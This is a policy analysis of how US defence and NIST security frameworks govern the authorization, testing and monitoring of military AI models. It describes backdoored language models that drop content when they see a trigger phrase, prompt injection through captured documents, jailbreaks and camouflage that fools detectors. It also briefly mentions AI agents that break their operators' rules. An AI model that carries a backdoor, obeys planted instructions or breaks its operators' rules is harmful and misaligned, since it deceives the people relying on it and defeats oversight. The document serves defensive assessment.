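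According to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, section 1507 of the 2026 defence act requires the secretary to provide a certification to Congress before eliminating cyber red teams that support operational testing. This protects existing teams, but people skilled at breaking into networks may know little about deceiving an image detector.

Section 1533 comes closest to creating a common standard. It required DoD to set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 to assess AI models, and to complete a department-wide assessment framework by June 2027. According to WilmerHale's summary, the framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles for using AI. Another section creates a task force on AI sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where DoD can train and experiment with models. Testers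 might also be able to use them to attack a model without endangering a live network. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 separately requires standard test methods.

The team could write a standard that sets a pass mark, such as no more than one successful attack in 300 from an approved list. This would be easy to audit and would make evidence from different units comparable, which is important for reciprocity. But it would also encourage developers to train their models against the list, and Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that had been built in much this way. A standard that fixed the testers' time, skill and access to the system, but let them choose the attacks, would be harder for developers to game, though two units that followed it could still get different results for the same model.

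## Comparison with general security and AI risk frameworks

General security and AI frameworks don't set a minimum standard for how well a model must resist attacks either. They mostly address other questions, such as whether an organization manages its security well or whether an AI system treats people fairly. Problems arise when evidence that answers one question is offered as an answer to another. For example, a vendor might present a security management certificate when the authorizing official wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the model.

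### What each framework covers

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, published in 2024, applies to a whole organization. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists the CSF's six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, and argues that governance should be central to all risk management. Each function is divided into outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of software. An organization writes one profile of the outcomes it achieves now and another of those it wants to achieve, and the differences between them become its list of work. DoD contrasts this organizational view with its own guide, which covers one system at a time and uses numbered controls.

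The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023, is easy to confuse with the RMF but has no authorization step. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It lists seven characteristics for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. Security is only part of one of them, and the others include safety, fairness and privacy. For security, NIST refers readers to the CSF and the RMF, and DoD presents the tailoring guide partly as a response to that referral.

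ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, which comprises the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to protect information. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets similar requirements for managing AI, including an assessment of how an AI system might affect individuals and society. Outside auditors certify organizations against both standards. Certification covers how an organization manages its work, so a company certified to both could still sell a detector that fails to detect painted trucks. DoD's *Pathway to AI Readiness* links to nine resources on risk management, including the AI RMF and DoDI 8510.01, but to no ISO standard. DoD also has its own certification scheme for contractors, CMMC.

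The last framework in the table, the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), is DoD's voluntary guide to the wider risks of AI.

| Framework | What is assessed | Who must comply | What threats are assumed | What the process produces | Who accepts the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tailoring guide | An AI model and its infrastructure layer | Nobody directly, but the instruction behind it binds all of DoD | Attacks on data, models and hosts, many of them from ATLAS | Evidence about the model in the host's authorization package | The host's authorizing official |
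| Unmodified RMF | One system within its boundary | Federal agencies, including DoD | Attack, error, equipment failure and natural events; CNSS adds insiders and skilled intruders | An ATO, with or without conditions, or a refusal | The authorizing official |
| CSF 2.0 | An organization's whole security programme | Federal agencies, under a 2017 executive order; voluntary for others | Whatever cyber risks the organization identifies | Current and target profiles | The organization's leaders |
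| AI RMF | An AI system and its effects on people | Nobody | Harm of any kind, including accidents and bias | Documented risks, measurements and decisions | Whoever the organization chooses |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A security management system | Organizations that want a certificate or whose customers demand one | Whatever the organization's risk assessment finds | A certificate | The owner of each risk |
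| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management system | As for ISO/IEC 27001 | Risks to the organization, individuals and society | A certificate and impact assessments | Designated managers |
| DAGR | One AI capability and those it depends on | Nobody | Social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks | Risk scores | A "decision maker" |

The first two rows are similar because the guide is the RMF with advice added. DoD holds that the ordinary RMF applies to AI systems but must be tailored to their "unique security considerations". Without the guide, a unit might treat a model as just another file and assess only the server.

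DoD also recommends that teams review an AI system's outputs at least at every reauthorization, in case the system now produces types of data that call for a higher rating. This advice suits AI particularly well because a model's output could be far more sensitive than any of its inputs. For example, a language model that reads a brigade's fuel orders might estimate where the brigade will move next, whereas a database would only return the orders.

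### DAGR's risk scores

DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* tells assessors to sort risks into the six kinds in the table and score each one by its probability and consequence. It recommends dealing with risks to data first, followed by infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the model, because a problem in one category undermines all the categories after it. For example, a model trained on false labels will give wrong results even if its server is secure.

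If assessors think a language model is likely to contain a backdoor and that the consequences would be extreme, the risk scores 12. If further checks persuade them that a backdoor is very unlikely, the score falls to 4. In one of DoD's illustrations, stakeholders accept a capability if every risk scores below 6, the total for each kind of risk is below 30, and there is no risk of harm to people or the environment.

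This method is weak because its "very unlikely" category covers every probability from zero to about 20%. A one-in-five chance of a backdoor gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance, although few commanders would treat them alike. The totals also depend on how assessors divide up the risks, so a team that lists one danger under three headings may get a higher total than a team that lists it once.

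DAGR is more useful than the tailoring guide on dependencies. If a planning tool relies on the language model, assessors estimate the strength of the relationship as a percentage, such as 30%. They multiply the model's remaining score for each kind of risk by 0.3 and add the result to the planning tool's score, so a technological score of 7 would add 2.1. The percentage is a guess, and one false summary might ruin a whole plan. But the calculation requires the team to find out which other systems rely on the model, and the tailoring guide has no equivalent step.

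DoD states that the questions in DAGR are neither go/no-go criteria nor an authorization to operate (ATO). A low score may help an authorizing official understand a system, but it doesn't permit anyone to run the system.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The CSF applies to AI, but an organization must work out for itself what an outcome such as "monitor software" means for a model. NIST is writing a profile to help. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), divides the subject into three areas. Secure covers protecting an organization's AI systems, Defend covers using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI. The tailoring guide deals mainly with Secure. An air base with no AI could still use Thwart, since an enemy could use a language model to write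 convincing emails to its mechanics.

NIST first examined existing publications and material gathered at meetings, then assessed how CSF 2.0 dealt with the threats it had identified, and finally recorded what was unique to AI. The draft has a table for each of the six CSF functions, with the three areas side by side. The Govern table is 20 pages long and the Recover table is six. Megas and colleagues do not intend the profile to replace existing frameworks.

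The profile is still unfinished. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and ideas for specific guidance among the themes of a workshop that January. These two themes are in tension. According to NIST, participants asked it to leave out guidelines that were too specific, because new technology would soon make them useless, but they also wanted more examples involving AI agents.

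After three more working sessions in April and May, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri expected the profile "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In mid-November, however, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft.

The page has a new name because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has not changed its older publications, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use "AI".

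### The COSAiS control overlays

NIST's other project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), will be a series of overlays for SP 800-53. It is closer to the tailoring guide because it uses the same catalogue of controls. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five uses of AI. NIST plans to cover these in four volumes and the method in a further report, IR 8605.

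| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive AI | Using and fine-tuning models that classify things or forecast events | IR 8605A |
| Generative AI | Adapting and using models that create content, such as chat assistants | IR 8605B |
| AI developers | Securing what developers produce, including model weights | IR 8605C |
| Single agent | A system that takes actions with limited human supervision | IR 8605D |
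| Multiple agents | Several agents that work together | IR 8605D |

A vehicle detector would fall under predictive AI, and a model that summarizes captured documents under generative AI.

The most detailed public document is an outline of the predictive overlay, which NIST (2026) issued for discussion in January. NIST maps the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls, marks the controls that an organization should already have, and adapts its choices to the use of AI. Each entry would show when in a model's life the control applies and, unlike DoD's lists, give the identifier of the attack it counters.

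NIST gives two business examples. Each has a model on the organization's own machines and a model in a supplier's cloud. In the first, a model reads sensor data, predicts which equipment will fail and orders repairs, much as an air base might do with its aircraft. In the second, a model screens job applicants' résumés. The résumé example is closer to the problem of painted launchers, because applicants write the text that the model judges and have a reason to deceive it.

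The outline's candidate controls include several that would help the reconnaissance drone, such as SI-7 (the integrity check missing from DoD's deployment list), provenance (SR-4) and penetration testing (CA-8). NIST also proposes responding automatically to integrity violations and restricting inputs to trusted sources, which CNSS adds only at a high integrity rating. Another candidate, differential privacy (SI-19(6)), adds random noise so that a model or data set reveals less about any one record, which makes membership inference harder.

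DoD could not adopt the overlay unchanged because NIST assumes a system rated moderate overall and the matching civilian baseline, whereas DoD uses the CNSS baselines. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and may revise it. NIST guidelines also do not bind national security systems, so DoD or CNSS would have to adopt the overlay before a military unit had to follow it. The overlays are optional even for civilian organizations, and NIST invites users to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

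NIST planned to publish drafts of the method and the predictive overlay by June 2026. In May, Pillitteri expected the predictive overlay that summer and the one for agents by early autumn. At the start of December, the project's main page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It is also revising the taxonomy that supplies the attack identifiers, so it may have to redo some of the mapping.

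### One tampered model under three frameworks

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum that directs national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions. A headquarters might download an open-weight language model to summarize captured documents, but someone could have tampered with the model so that it omits every mention of bridges whenever a document contains a certain phrase. The attacker could have altered a copy on a download site or poisoned the model before its publisher released it.

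**The tailoring guide** would have the headquarters bring the model into an authorized development environment, with controls on what enters and leaves. DoD names three controls as examples for assessing algorithms and data:

- SI-7 (integrity checking) would expose the altered copy, because its fingerprint would differ from the publisher's. It would not expose a model that somebody had poisoned before release.
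- SA-11(1) (static code analysis) could find malicious code packed into the file but not a backdoor in the weights.
- SR-8 (notification agreements) requires a supplier to report any compromise of its products. The publisher of a free model has signed no such agreement.

The team would then test the model and put the results in the host's authorization package. If the team found no problems, the authorizing official would still have to decide whether a clean fingerprint and passed tests were enough. The official could refuse authorization, or grant it on the condition that analysts read the original of any document about a planned target.

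**The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF)** would involve the headquarters' parent command before anyone downloaded the model. Under Govern, the command's leaders would set their risk tolerance and decide how to vet suppliers, which could include a rule on free models. Under Identify, staff would list the software in use and check its authenticity and integrity before using it. A fingerprint check would satisfy that outcome, though the CSF does not specify one. The framework is most useful after someone discovers the backdoor. Staff would use the inventory to find which other offices run the model, then isolate those copies. They would also verify a backup's integrity before restoring it, which matters because the backup probably contains the same backdoor. But the CSF does not require a named official to approve the model.

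Under the **AI Risk Management Framework**, the team would start with what the summaries are for. In Map, it would record who relies on them, what could happen if one were wrong, and which components came from outside. In Measure, it would evaluate security and resilience alongside accuracy and the other characteristics. In Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead and, if so, keep monitoring the downloaded model and make sure that somebody could switch it off. The team might conclude that the model should sort documents for analysts and never replace the originals, which would reduce the harm from an undetected backdoor. It would still need the CSF or the RMF for the details of security.

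None of the three frameworks gives testers a way to guess the trigger phrase. If the headquarters had time for only one, the guide would be the best choice because it leads to a decision by someone with the power to refuse. The AI RMF's questions about use would add the most to it and take little time to answer.

### Does AI need a security framework of its own?

Some people argue that defence AI doesn't need its own risk management framework, because AI systems are software and existing controls already govern software. In their view, another framework would only take up time and split responsibility.

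NIST supports the claim that AI systems are software, stating that SP 800-53 offers a foundation for managing AI risk with methods "similar to those required for any type of software". The best objection is that a model's behaviour does not come from instructions that someone could read and correct. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a kind of incident in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to.

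Defenders of existing security frameworks can reply that these have always covered unpredictable things too. An intelligence agency cannot read its analysts' minds, so it limits what they can open, records what they do and removes their access if they misbehave. It can do the same with a model. This reply seems right, though it changes the premise from "AI systems are software" to "AI systems are parts of information systems". The comparison with people is also limited because, unlike an analyst, the same untrustworthy model can run in ten headquarters at once.

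The claim that existing controls are enough is harder to defend. Input validation controls nominally apply to a drone's camera, but they do not stop a painted launcher from deceiving the classifier. NIST has asked reviewers of the predictive overlay to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks. However, of the 11 sample controls in the outline, NIST planned to add explanation to all, adjust a setting in one, and reword the requirement in none. The sample is small and NIST chose it, but it suggests that many controls need better instructions more than they need replacing. A new framework also would not supply defences that researchers have yet to invent, such as a reliable one against evasion.

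Extra frameworks take time, since a unit that used every framework in the table would assess the same model under several sets of headings. They can also split responsibility. If a "decision maker" accepts the DAGR score and an authorizing official signs the ATO, each may assume the other has examined the tests for backdoors. One objection is that AI-specific guidance can save time, because without it each unit must work out for itself how to apply a software control to a file of weights. Defenders of the general frameworks can accept this and still oppose a separate framework, since an overlay or a guide can explain the controls without adding another approval.

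The argument therefore justifies rejecting a second approval process for AI, but not rejecting guidance written for AI. US agencies have mostly followed this distinction. Pillitteri described NIST's new guidance as "not a rip and replace", and the key practices on AI incidents build on CSF 2.0. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports plans to update the existing guidelines on incident response, although NIST is also exploring new resources for model developers.

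The remaining disagreement is over whether authorizing officials can learn to judge evidence about models. If they can, one process is enough. Otherwise, somebody with the right expertise should have the power to stop a model before it reaches them, even though this adds another approval. DoD already requires these officials to have relevant expertise in the technology, so it would take less work to enforce that rule first.

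### What is different about defence

Civilian frameworks mostly let an organization decide which attackers to consider. A foreign state could release a useful open-weight model, wait a year for others to adopt it, and then exploit a hidden backdoor. A retailer could reasonably ignore that possibility, but an army cannot, because it is a natural target. The CNSS baselines suit an army better than a civilian risk assessment does because they assume skilled and persistent attackers from the start.

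Secrecy limits who can help when a model fails, because an outside auditor or the model's publisher may not be cleared to see the documents that caused the failure. The key practices for AI incidents, which are voluntary and aimed mainly at AI developers, include sharing information publicly. An army that finds a trigger phrase in its summarizing model has a reason not to disclose it, because the enemy would learn of the discovery and change methods. But keeping it secret would leave hospitals and companies that use the same model exposed.

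Recovery is also harder in combat. A company can replace a corrupted model by downloading a clean copy, but a drone crew whose radio link is jammed has to use whatever is already on board. The unit must therefore load a verified spare copy of the model in advance and practise flying without the classifier. The enemy may also capture the drone and extract the model's weights, which civilian recovery plans are unlikely to cover.

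Weapons fit badly into frameworks that treat all harm to people as a failure. DoD's DAGR illustration, for example, includes a condition that there be no risk of human harm, which no weapon could meet. Security ratings also stop at "high". Corrupted data that disrupts a whole military service's payroll and corrupted data that sends a missile into a village could both earn a high integrity rating, and the two systems would start from the same integrity controls. The authorizing official would have to notice the difference without help from the rating.

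That official's role is the clearest contrast with the civilian frameworks. Under ISO/IEC 27001, different managers can own different risks, and the CSF leaves the organization to assign responsibility. For a military system, one named government official accepts the security risk. This makes it easier to find out afterwards who approved a tampered model. But the official doesn't command the people who use the model, and a commander may never read the authorization package. If the approval depends on analysts checking the originals, the official should write that rule into the conditions of the ATO and make sure the commander receives them.

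## Authorization when models change every few weeks

An ATO, with or without conditions, rests on evidence about a system at the time of assessment. A maintenance database may change little in a year, but a headquarters that uses a commercial language model to summarize captured documents could go through many versions of the model. Attackers will also have developed attacks that were unknown during the tests. DoD requires a review of a deployed system's security controls at least once a year, so if the vendor releases a version every month, the model may change twelve times between reviews.

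Approval can also take longer than a model stays current. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate* quotes Katie Arrington, the acting CIO in April 2025, on a plan to use AI tools to shorten a software approval process that took "months or years". A unit that waited six months for approval to run a model with monthly releases would start six versions behind.

### When a new model needs a new decision

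The tailoring guide avoids part of this delay by sending models through Assess Only, so replacing one usually leaves the host's ATO in place unless the authorizing official judges that the system's risk posture has changed. Suppose the vendor's new version writes better summaries of the same documents on the same server. The team scans and tests it, adds the results to the package, and the ATO probably stands. If the new version can also search the headquarters' email, an instruction planted in a captured document might cause it to expose the staff's messages, and the official has good reason to reconsider the authorization. DoD also wants supply chain risk reassessed whenever a supplier releases new functions.

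Gradual change is harder to judge. Suppose planted instructions succeed 2% of the time against the version the official approved, and each monthly update raises that rate by a tenth. After twelve updates the rate is 2% × 1.1¹², or about 6.3%, roughly three times what the official accepted, though no single update would have looked alarming. Testers would need about 80,000 attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, from 2% to 2.2% (at the usual 5% significance level), but only about 340 on each to detect the rise from 2% to 6.3%. Teams should compare every new version with the one the official approved, as well as with last month's. DoD does not specify a comparison.

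### Continuous authorization

DoD's older answer to frequent change is continuous authorization, or cATO. According to the department's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, an organization with a cATO may keep assessing and deploying subsystems within an authorization boundary, provided they meet the agreed risk tolerances. The assessment covers the team's processes, skills and software platform, so the department in effect approves how the team works and lets the products change.

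The rules come from the Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memorandum signed by David McKeown. It criticizes the department for concentrating on obtaining ATOs and neglecting to monitor systems afterwards. A system needs three competencies to qualify:

- **Continuous monitoring** means that all the system's security controls feed a dashboard that the authorizing official can see. Automated checks should report as close to real time as is feasible. Manual ones, such as an inspection of the locks on a server room, can follow their own timetable.
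- **Active cyber defence** is the ability to respond to attacks in real time or nearly so. Scanning and patching are not enough. The team must be able to deploy countermeasures, and the official must stay in constant contact with DoD's cyber forces.
- **A secure software supply chain** requires the team to build its software with an approved DevSecOps reference design, a template for the tools and checks that code passes through before release.

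The authorizing official and the component's chief information security officer take the request to their DoD counterpart, who decides. A cATO has no expiry date, but DoD can revoke it if monitoring reveals poor security, if the department's tolerance for risk changes, or after an incident caused by careless practice. A system that loses its cATO can keep running under the underlying ATO, because the cATO changes only the requirements for renewing that ATO.

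The squadron that retrains its drone classifier every month could have its pipeline test each new version, sign the weights and release them without asking the official to approve every update. The dashboard would soon show that a drone had rejected a weights file with the wrong hash, but it would show every control working normally even if the classifier missed a launcher painted to fool it. The official would therefore also need measures of the model's behaviour, such as how often analysts disagree with the classifier and how each version performs against a set of attacks.

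DoD has not published criteria for granting AI systems a continuous authorization to operate (cATO). In July 2025, it expected the CIO and CDAO to define what AI systems need for a cATO. A year later, the Department of War's *Library* listed evaluation criteria for DevSecOps but none for AI. In August 2026, CDAO was still referring AI teams to the DevSecOps material.

A commercial model fits the scheme less well than the squadron's own model because the vendor trains it in a pipeline that DoD neither runs nor monitors. A cATO would cover only what happens after the model arrives, so the headquarters could show that it tests and installs new versions carefully, but not that the vendor trained them carefully.

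### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

On 24 September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which would apply the same idea across the department. The department criticized the RMF for static checklists, manual work and "snapshot in time" assessments. The Department of Defense's diagram, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, assigns the seven RMF steps to the Construct's five phases as follows.

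| Phase | RMF steps | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Prepare, Categorize, Select | The mission owner, engineers and cyber defenders choose the security requirements |
| Build | Implement | The team puts the requirements in place and starts sending data to monitoring tools |
| Test | Assess | The team runs automated tests, with penetration testing for high-risk systems |
| Onboard | Authorize | A cybersecurity service provider reviews the risk and connects the system fully or partly |
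| Operations | Monitor | Staff watch dashboards and alerts, and a watch officer can disconnect a high-risk system |

The Construct looks more like a plan to run the RMF process faster, with more automation and a larger role for the people who defend the network, than a replacement for it. Its diagram keeps every RMF step in the original order. MeriTalk, however, described the Construct as replacing the RMF and noted that it followed months of vows to "blow up" the old framework. The department's announcement encouraged this reading by referring to "the previous Risk Management Framework".

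That larger role could matter for AI because the service provider can isolate a new system, add sensors and review its risk further before connecting it fully. This would suit a model that has passed only some of its tests. The watch officer's power to disconnect a system is harder to apply. If the drone's classifier suddenly reports far fewer launchers, an officer watching the network may not know whether someone has attacked the classifier or the launchers have gone, and disconnecting it mid-mission could do more harm than leaving it on.

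The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* defines, in one sentence each, the ten tenets that accompany the phases: automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and ATO, DevSecOps, cyber survivability, training, enterprise services and inheritance, operationalization, reciprocity, and cybersecurity assessments. They overlap considerably, and three of the definitions mention monitoring. The training tenet refers to "RMF practitioners", which is further evidence that the RMF will stay in use. The critical controls tenet may have the largest practical effect, because it would direct attention to the controls that matter most. But the document doesn't list those controls, so a unit can't tell whether they include checking a model's weights. The announcement, the diagram and the tenets do not mention AI.

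The Construct was still not a full set of working rules in late 2026. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, reported in late 2025 that the policy lacked detail and that the government shutdown had delayed its implementation plan and funding. The CIO's library had no document on the Construct in July 2026. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that Kirsten Davies told a Baltimore conference around June that the department was "already moving out" on overhauling the RMF and the ATO process. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that Davies was taking over the White House post. If she gives up the Pentagon job, someone else will have to finish the overhaul. For now, an official deciding whether to authorize an AI system should follow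 DoDI 8510.01 and treat the Construct as a statement of the department's intentions.

### A deadline of 30 days

Officials already face pressure to field models quickly, so they can't wait for the new process. The 30-day target in the Department of War's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 applies to the delivery schedule that CDAO must agree with AI vendors. It requires the ability to deliver new models quickly but doesn't oblige a unit to field every one by day 30. Its main effect is commercial, because vendors that can't meet the schedule will find it harder to sell their models to the department.

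The Department of War does not explain how authorization fits into the 30 days. If a vendor needs ten days to deliver a model, twenty remain for scanning, testing and review. Twenty days may be enough for a model that drafts letters, but testers who have to invent new attacks against a targeting aid could easily need longer.

The memorandum lists ATOs among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with testing, contracting and hiring. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate obstacles for immediate resolution. The board can't waive agency heads' legal duty to protect their systems. But the memorandum sets no criteria for granting a waiver, and it doesn't require the board to consult the authorizing official who would have to accept the resulting risk.

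The measures of success also favour speed. CDAO must track how fast the department's seven leading AI projects deploy their systems, how much people use AI systems and how those systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the measures of use and effect. The memorandum requires no equivalent measure of security, such as the share of models that testers have attacked before release. A programme manager who skips those tests would therefore look better on the monthly report, as long as nothing went wrong.

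The strategy extends to classified work. One of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, is supposed to give leading models to three million personnel "at all classification levels", and in 2026 DoD reached agreements with AI companies to run commercial models on classified networks. These networks make some attacks harder, because an outsider can't query the model directly, but they also complicate updates. If the network has no connection to the vendor's machines, somebody has to bring in each new version and check it on arrival, and the vendor can't watch for misbehaviour as it would with its public service.

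### The September 2026 software instruction

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September, already makes some of the Construct's ideas binding. It applies to nearly all the department's software outside early research and prototyping. It directs components to use continuous authorization and to treat tests and security scans as continuous activities rather than "final gates". All software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how its developers built it and how secure it is.

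The instruction also tightens the rules on reciprocity. When a software platform supplies the standard evidence, authorizing officials "will accept" it and avoid repeating the assessment. An official could probably still find the remaining risk too high for a particular mission, because the instruction concerns evidence and requires platforms to identify the risks that remain. The examples of standard evidence are component lists, build records, security scans and data on how the software is running. A new version of a language model could come with all of these without any record of how often prompt injection works against it.

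Some human checks remain despite the faster pace. Development teams must still carry out adversarial tests, including tests of the pipeline itself, and plan periodic government tests that are independent of the automated ones. Testing the pipeline is sensible because an intruder who controls it can send users a corrupt model with valid paperwork.

A separate part of the instruction covers AI-assisted code. As Harper reported, the department treats this code as "unverified input" and puts it through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. A human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, and developers remain accountable for the result. Staff may not enter non-public DoD code into a generative AI tool unless the department hosts or has approved the tool.

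Teams must also record which models, versions and significant data sets they used to generate or test software, which helps when models change often. If researchers find that one version of a coding assistant tended to omit password checks, a unit can look up which of its programs that version helped to write. The rule on human approval may be harder to maintain. A reviewer who used to see ten critical changes a week may see a hundred once an AI tool writes them, and may start approving code without reading it closely.

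### The GAO review of October 2026

The GAO report of 14 October 2026 is the most recent outside check on how DoD manages AI as it accelerates. A Senate committee had asked for the review in a report. GAO reviewed responsible AI, DoD's programme for making AI safe, trustworthy, lawful and ethical, which covers much more than cybersecurity. It studied the department's guidance, questioned CDAO officials and examined AI uses from selected services and agencies, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

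As background, GAO cites a count of 378 AI uses from CDAO officials. The count does not show how many of those uses have an ATO or how many models have undergone adversarial testing.

CDAO writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out, under a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. GAO found problems with the forum for settling disagreements between the two sides and with the supply of people who understand the subject. It recommended clearer rules for the forum and that CDAO address its workforce needs for responsible AI. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on similar matters, which implies that the recommendations alone had not been enough.

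These findings still matter for security, because authorizing officials rely on CDAO for performance standards and much of the guidance on testing models. CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The official who oversees the office responsible for trustworthy AI can therefore also waive requirements that slow AI down.

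### Is delay the greater risk?

In the January memorandum, the secretary argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means whether a model does what its operators intend, not whether it resists attack. But the memorandum also treats ATOs as blockers, which extends the argument to security, and the argument needs several more premises to hold there.

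The argument for rapid authorization begins with the claim that military AI is a race, in which the side that fields systems and learns from them fastest gains an advantage. This is plausible for tasks where the two sides compete directly, such as finding targets before the enemy moves them. It is less plausible for a model that processes travel claims, where a month's delay costs money and frustrates users but doesn't help the enemy.

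The argument also depends on new models being enough better than old ones that waiting does harm. This is often true of language models, and a newer version may resist attacks that defeat the older one. Frequent updates might also spoil an enemy's preparations, since camouflage tuned to one version of a detector may fail against the next. But this protection is unreliable, because the Fraunhofer team's splinter camouflage worked against related detectors too.

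A 2025 Department of Defense memorandum supports the premise that authorization causes much of the delay, stating that authorization processes "often hinder" rapid deployment. The same sentence adds that the department lacks enough visibility into the security of its supply chains, so the process seems to be slow and still leave important things unknown. Neither the memorandum nor the January strategy breaks the delay down by cause, and the strategy also lists contracting, hiring and data sharing as blockers. If a unit spends eight months on a contract and one month on security review, skipping the review will not shorten the delay much.

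The last premise is that delay does more harm than fielding a model on thinner evidence. This is the hardest to establish because delay usually does harm every day, and people notice it, while an insecure model may do no harm for years and then fail when first used in war, if the enemy has saved a working attack. The failure could also be widespread, since units that installed the latest model within the same month would have the same weakness. Commanders who had come to rely on the model might have stopped practising without it.

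Supporters of speed can reply that monitoring and rollback limit the damage, because a unit that notices the new version failing can return to the old one, and containers make this easier. How well this works depends on how much harm the model can do before the rollback is complete. Suppose a supply model sends 200 requests an hour and an attack corrupts 5% of them. If staff take six hours to notice and two to restore the old version, they have 80 bad requests to find and cancel. If an air-defence model fails during a ten-minute missile raid, the raid will be over before staff can correct the failure.

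Rollback also requires a sound earlier version that the unit can still use. A vendor that hosts its own model may have withdrawn the old one, so the unit needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep old versions available. If the flaw has been in the model for several versions, going back one version will not remove it.

The case for speed, like that for relying on test scores, is therefore strong only where people can notice and undo mistakes. Where the first serious mistake may decide a battle, the official should insist on the longer tests even if they delay the model beyond 30 days. Many systems fall between these extremes, and officials could approve them for limited use. A headquarters could give a new model to a few analysts within the month, let them compare its summaries with the original documents, and keep it out of targeting until the testers had finished.

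## Contractors, suppliers and legal duties

The tailoring guide advises DoD's own staff, so a company that trains a model for DoD has to follow it only if the law or its contract requires it to. DoD usually turns security advice into a contractor's duty through standard contract clauses in its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Congress can also order DoD to write an internal policy, which binds the military services and defence agencies but affects companies only through what those offices then require of them. Congress used both methods in the 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025.

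### Section 1512 and the department-wide policy

In section 1512, Congress gave DoD 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems and models. The policy must cover a system's whole life, set standards for testing and monitoring, include training requirements for staff, and address seven threats.

| Threat in section 1512 | What happens | Nearest entry in the tailoring guide's tables |
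| --- | --- | --- |
| Model serialization attack | Code hidden in a model file runs when someone loads the file | Supply chain compromise |
| Model tampering | An attacker alters the weights or the training process | Logic corruption; erode model integrity |
| Data leakage | A model or its surroundings reveal private information | Exfiltration via inference API; invert model |
| Adversarial prompt injection | A model obeys instructions planted in text it reads | Injection attacks |
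| Model extraction | An attacker builds a copy from the model's answers | Extract model |
| Model jailbreak | A user persuades a model to break its rules | None |
| Supply chain attack | An attacker corrupts a component before delivery | Supply chain compromise |

The statutory list covers language models better than DoD's tables do, since it names both prompt injection and jailbreaks, but it covers sensors and weapons less well. Congress did not name evasion, denial of service or chaff data, and painting a launcher to look like a truck fits none of the seven threats. The word "including" before the list allows DoD to add others, but an office that treated the list as complete could write a policy that suits chatbots and does little to protect a drone squadron.

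Data poisoning is also missing from section 1512, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it there. Congress put data poisoning and counterfeit parts in section 1513, which covers contractors, so anyone using that summary as a checklist should compare it with the act.

No public copy of the policy seems to exist, and a month after the deadline the CIO's library still had no replacement for the tailoring guide. Congress also wanted a report by 31 August on how well DoD's AI security practices work, where the gaps are, and the risks of AI software that staff use without authorization. That report doesn't seem to be public either, but this is only weak evidence that DoD missed the deadline, because the report is due to the two armed services committees and section 1512 does not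 require anyone to publish it.

### Section 1513 and the companies that build models

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires DoD to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI, and then to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" so that contractors must follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, supply chains, tampering, theft, accidental exposure, monitoring and incident reporting. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft of the technology or tampering with it would cause.

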